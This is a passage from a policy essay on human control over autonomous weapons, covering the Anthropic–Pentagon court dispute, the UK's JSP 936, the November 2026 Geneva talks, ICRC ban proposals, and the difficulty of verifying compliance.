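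The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

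Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that wants a say in how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs, but neither settles that question.

The two framings support the supplier's claim in different ways. Manufacturers tell customers when a product is safe to use, such as how much weight an aircraft can carry. A developer that says its model is too unreliable to select targets is giving similar advice, and someone with technocentric views should take it seriously until tests show the model is reliable enough. A developer that objects to any machine selecting targets is making a moral demand that no test result would change.

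The government has a fair point about both accountability and reliability. An elected government answers for how its forces fight, while a company answers mainly to its owners. A commander needs to know that a contractor will not alter or withdraw a system mid-operation. Limits set by contract would also vary by supplier, and the Pentagon could avoid them by buying a different model.

But the government's argument is a better case for public rules than for no restrictions. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it or waive the review it requires. If Congress passed the Senate committee's draft, the same limits would apply to every supplier and every future defence secretary, and much less would depend on one company's contract.

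### How Britain turns principles into duties

Britain has no equivalent dispute over a named weapon or supplier. Its main policy, JSP 936, covers a much wider range of software and applies to recruitment tools as well as missiles. The 2024 directive makes the UK Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles binding on staff, using "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

Under the principle of responsibility, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Defence Journal reported that all of them had done so by late 2025. Each organisation's board must also send one of the ministry's top civil servants an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. For every agreed use of a system, someone must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. If the use changes, the team must review this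 arrangement.

The principle of reliability requires teams to set performance targets for a stated operating context and show that the system meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more dangerous. When AI takes over a human task, the team must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may only need to show that the new arrangement is at least as good overall. This test is technocentric, and it requires the ministry to know how well its people performed the task before.

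The policy's treatment of understanding is even more technocentric. The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and concludes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". That would be little help to an officer in the anthropocentric design who wanted to know why the software had picked out a particular truck. Yet the same policy describes humans as "unique moral agents" who keep responsibility, and requires teams to analyse which tasks go to people and which to machines, to prevent gaps in accountability.

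Teams must also rate the ethical risk of each use. The organisation handles minor risks itself, while the gravest go to a top civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating depends on the risk that remains if all the safeguards are "working as intended". This is a weakness when one of the safeguards is a person. Suppose the launcher team assumes that its reviewer catches 80 per cent of the three wrong vehicles in each shift, so that an average of 0.6 get through. If the reviewer is rushed and catches only 30 per cent, 2.1 get through. The risk could then be rated too low and the system sent to too junior an official.

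The ministry could fix this by requiring evidence from trials before a team may count a reviewer as a safeguard. The change would be modest, because JSP 936 already requires teams to involve users in testing.

Britain has deliberately not drawn up a list of forbidden systems. In the ministry's view, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and almost any concept could in principle be delivered responsibly. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

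### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The British directive aims for meaningful human control, achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Diplomats have moved towards similar wording. For years, supporters of a treaty asked for meaningful human control over every autonomous weapon, but experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have more recently worked with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

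The newer phrase resembles a compromise between the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the older demand for meaningful human control. It lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon, the target and the surroundings, which answers the objection that meaningful human control would make missile defence impossible.

However, the phrase leaves open who judges the context. If each state decides for itself, a government could conclude that jamming makes supervision inappropriate in the places where civilians most need it. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a background paper on the term in 2025. But delegations were still debating the term's meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), which monitors the talks for disarmament groups.

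The older phrase, "meaningful human control", was flexible too. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) uses a list by the legal researchers Boutin and Woodcock of what such control might require, including an understanding of how the system works, ways to monitor its reliability and precise limits for each mission. It concludes that standard army procedures already give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control. An army that already meets the standard would not have to change much to adopt it.

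Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants complained in early 2026 that the draft had lost agreed language on the predictability, traceability and reliability of systems. Without that language, a state could promise appropriate human judgement over a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC argues that people cannot limit effects they cannot anticipate, so a rule about human control needs some requirement of predictability to work.

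### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In 2023, states gave the expert group a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to go further and negotiate on the basis of the chair's text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The chair told a UN meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November.

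A clear majority there backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording weakened during the last two days.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
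| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to it. Russia also reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Much of this happened in private, and Løvold favours a treaty, so who objected to what is less certain than the final text.

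The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The US preference fits its view that a person can make the necessary legal judgements when deploying a weapon. Russia had said in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

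Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side. They and many other governments argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The United States and Russia both objected to a new treaty, and they could do so without claiming that machines choose targets better than people do. A government could oppose a treaty and still require a human to approve every attack by its own forces. The divide in Geneva therefore does not match the two framings very closely.

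The conference's Swiss president and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The result is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts will now draft an instrument instead of elements for one. Losing the word "negotiate" also hurt treaty supporters less than the reactions suggest, because the convention works by consensus and Russia or the United States could have blocked a protocol at the end of formal negotiations as well. Losing the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was more serious, because the experts now start without agreement that anything should be prohibited.

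Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must look elsewhere. They could write a treaty without the objectors, as states did with anti-personnel landmines. It would bind only the states that joined, but it might influence manufacturers and allies. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack.

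### Banning weapons that target people

On 3 December, less than two weeks after the conference, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed to find and attack people directly. Laurent Gisel, who speaks for the ICRC on the subject, told Al-Monitor (2026) that it wants to prohibit only two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that target people and those whose effects operators cannot adequately predict.

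The legal case for the first ban begins with how quickly a person's status can change. A soldier may surrender in the last seconds before a strike, while a tank cannot surrender, although its crew can. The ICRC (2026) argues in a position paper that attacks on people are therefore especially hard to keep lawful. Its working paper for the August talks adds that such weapons could attack wounded or surrendering fighters, and might breach the ban on "no quarter", the refusal to leave survivors.

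The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. An August post on its blog argued that automated force would most affect the people least able to build such weapons or resist them. The weapons may also be cheap, which makes armed groups likely to get them.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature. A rocket launcher qualifies, but a civilian lorry carrying ammunition does not, even though it may be a lawful target for a human pilot. This restriction does a lot of good and sacrifices little military advantage, because machines would not have to determine what an ordinary object is being used for. It would clearly have prohibited the use of the Russian drone that was looking for fuel canisters in Zaporizhzhia.

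Someone who judges by performance would object to a permanent ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons. The ban would forbid a future drone even if it recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do, while artillery crews who cannot see their targets could keep firing. The ICRC's legal argument is vulnerable to this objection because it depends partly on what is difficult for machines. Better drones would not weaken its ethical argument, but artillery is a problem for that argument too, and for arguments from dignity.

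A better reply is that states cannot easily reverse the spread of a cheap weapon once they learn that it performs badly. The ICRC points to blinding lasers, which states banned under the same convention before anyone had used them widely. The precedent supports acting early, but few armies were eager to have blinding lasers, and many want autonomous drones. States could answer the worry about future performance by banning the weapons now and agreeing to review the ban after a fixed period.

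The ban would also need a careful definition of "anti-personnel". A manufacturer could describe a drone that attacks any occupied truck as an anti-vehicle weapon, even though it kills people as surely as one that attacks anyone carrying a rifle. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would close much of that loophole, so the ban works better with the ICRC's other restrictions than alone.

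The policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Main demands on people | Main demands on systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate care, training and senior approval | Realistic tests; keep within limits of time and area | Pentagon policy |
| Senate committee's draft | Exercise judgement and supervise | Means to intervene, manual fail-safes and records | Not law |
| UK JSP 936 | Named officers, yearly statements and agreed accountability | Performance targets for stated conditions | Binding on ministry staff |
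| ICRC proposals | Anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | Never target people; attack only objects military by nature | Proposed treaty rules |
| Geneva mandate | None yet | None yet | Talks in 2027 and 2028 |

### Whether anyone can check compliance

Arms-control treaties work best when each side can check on the other. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed to tell a banned missile from a permitted one, and experts built a detector that did so by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this case with AI, where no instrument can examine a neural network and establish, to every expert's satisfaction, what it will do.

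A rule about human involvement is even harder to inspect in advance. The same drone may attack by itself or wait for an operator, depending on a software setting that engineers can change after the inspectors leave. Monitoring large data centres would not help much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which surveys ways to check rules on large-scale AI, acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, ran on a chip that anyone can buy.

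Records are a more promising check, at least within one country. If an auditor finds that one analyst approved 600 targets in a ten-hour shift, that is one a minute, which is too fast for careful review. But an average of 20 minutes per target would not prove that the analyst had thought about any of them. Such records can show a breach more easily than they can establish compliance. Auditors could learn more by planting mistakes and counting how many the analyst caught, although few governments would let a rival do this.

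*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control on five dimensions: how well a state understands a system, how well it can predict the system, override it and audit it afterwards, and how much time it has to intervene. The paper reports finding no published weights for these dimensions, and the choice of weights can change the score substantially. A weapon that scores zero on override and 0.9 on everything else would total 0.72 with equal weights (4 × 0.2 × 0.9), but 0.45 if override counted for half.

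The paper sets its pass mark at the lowest score among systems that satisfy certain legal constraints. Any system that scores below the mark therefore fails at least one constraint, but a system that scores above it may also fail one. Such a score could help auditors reject bad systems, but it would be a mistake to use it to certify that a system meets the constraints.

A performance standard seems easier to check because testers can count errors, but showing that errors are rare takes many trials. If a weapon made no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate in those conditions was below about 1 per cent, because a weapon with a 1 per cent error rate would get through all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

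Trial results may not hold outside the conditions tested. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, warns that enemies and field conditions can undermine assurance that relies on testing alone. Systems that adapt in use are even harder to assure, because the version in the field may no longer be the one that passed, and every change could require another 300 trials.

Domestic procedures can handle some of this. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined a hypothetical targeting system and found that American rules explicitly cover testing AI in its expected operating conditions. But some of the detail is in supplementary guidance rather than the core rules for buying software, so programme staff who consulted only the core rules could miss it.

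Performance testing has an extra problem between rivals, because a state that let foreign inspectors run 300 trials would show them which disguises fool its weapon. It would probably refuse, or offer a version of the weapon it did not intend to use. Rivals therefore have no good way at present to verify either kind of rule in advance, though a government can do much to enforce both on its own forces.

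Lack of inspection is a weaker objection to a treaty than it may seem. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and much of humanitarian law depends on investigating conduct after the event. Some breaches by autonomous weapons also leave physical evidence. The forensic evidence that the Zaporizhzhia drone had no link to an operator would help prove a breach of a rule requiring such a link. But the wreckage might not show whether a person had chosen the petrol station before launch, and investigators would need the attacker's records to establish that.
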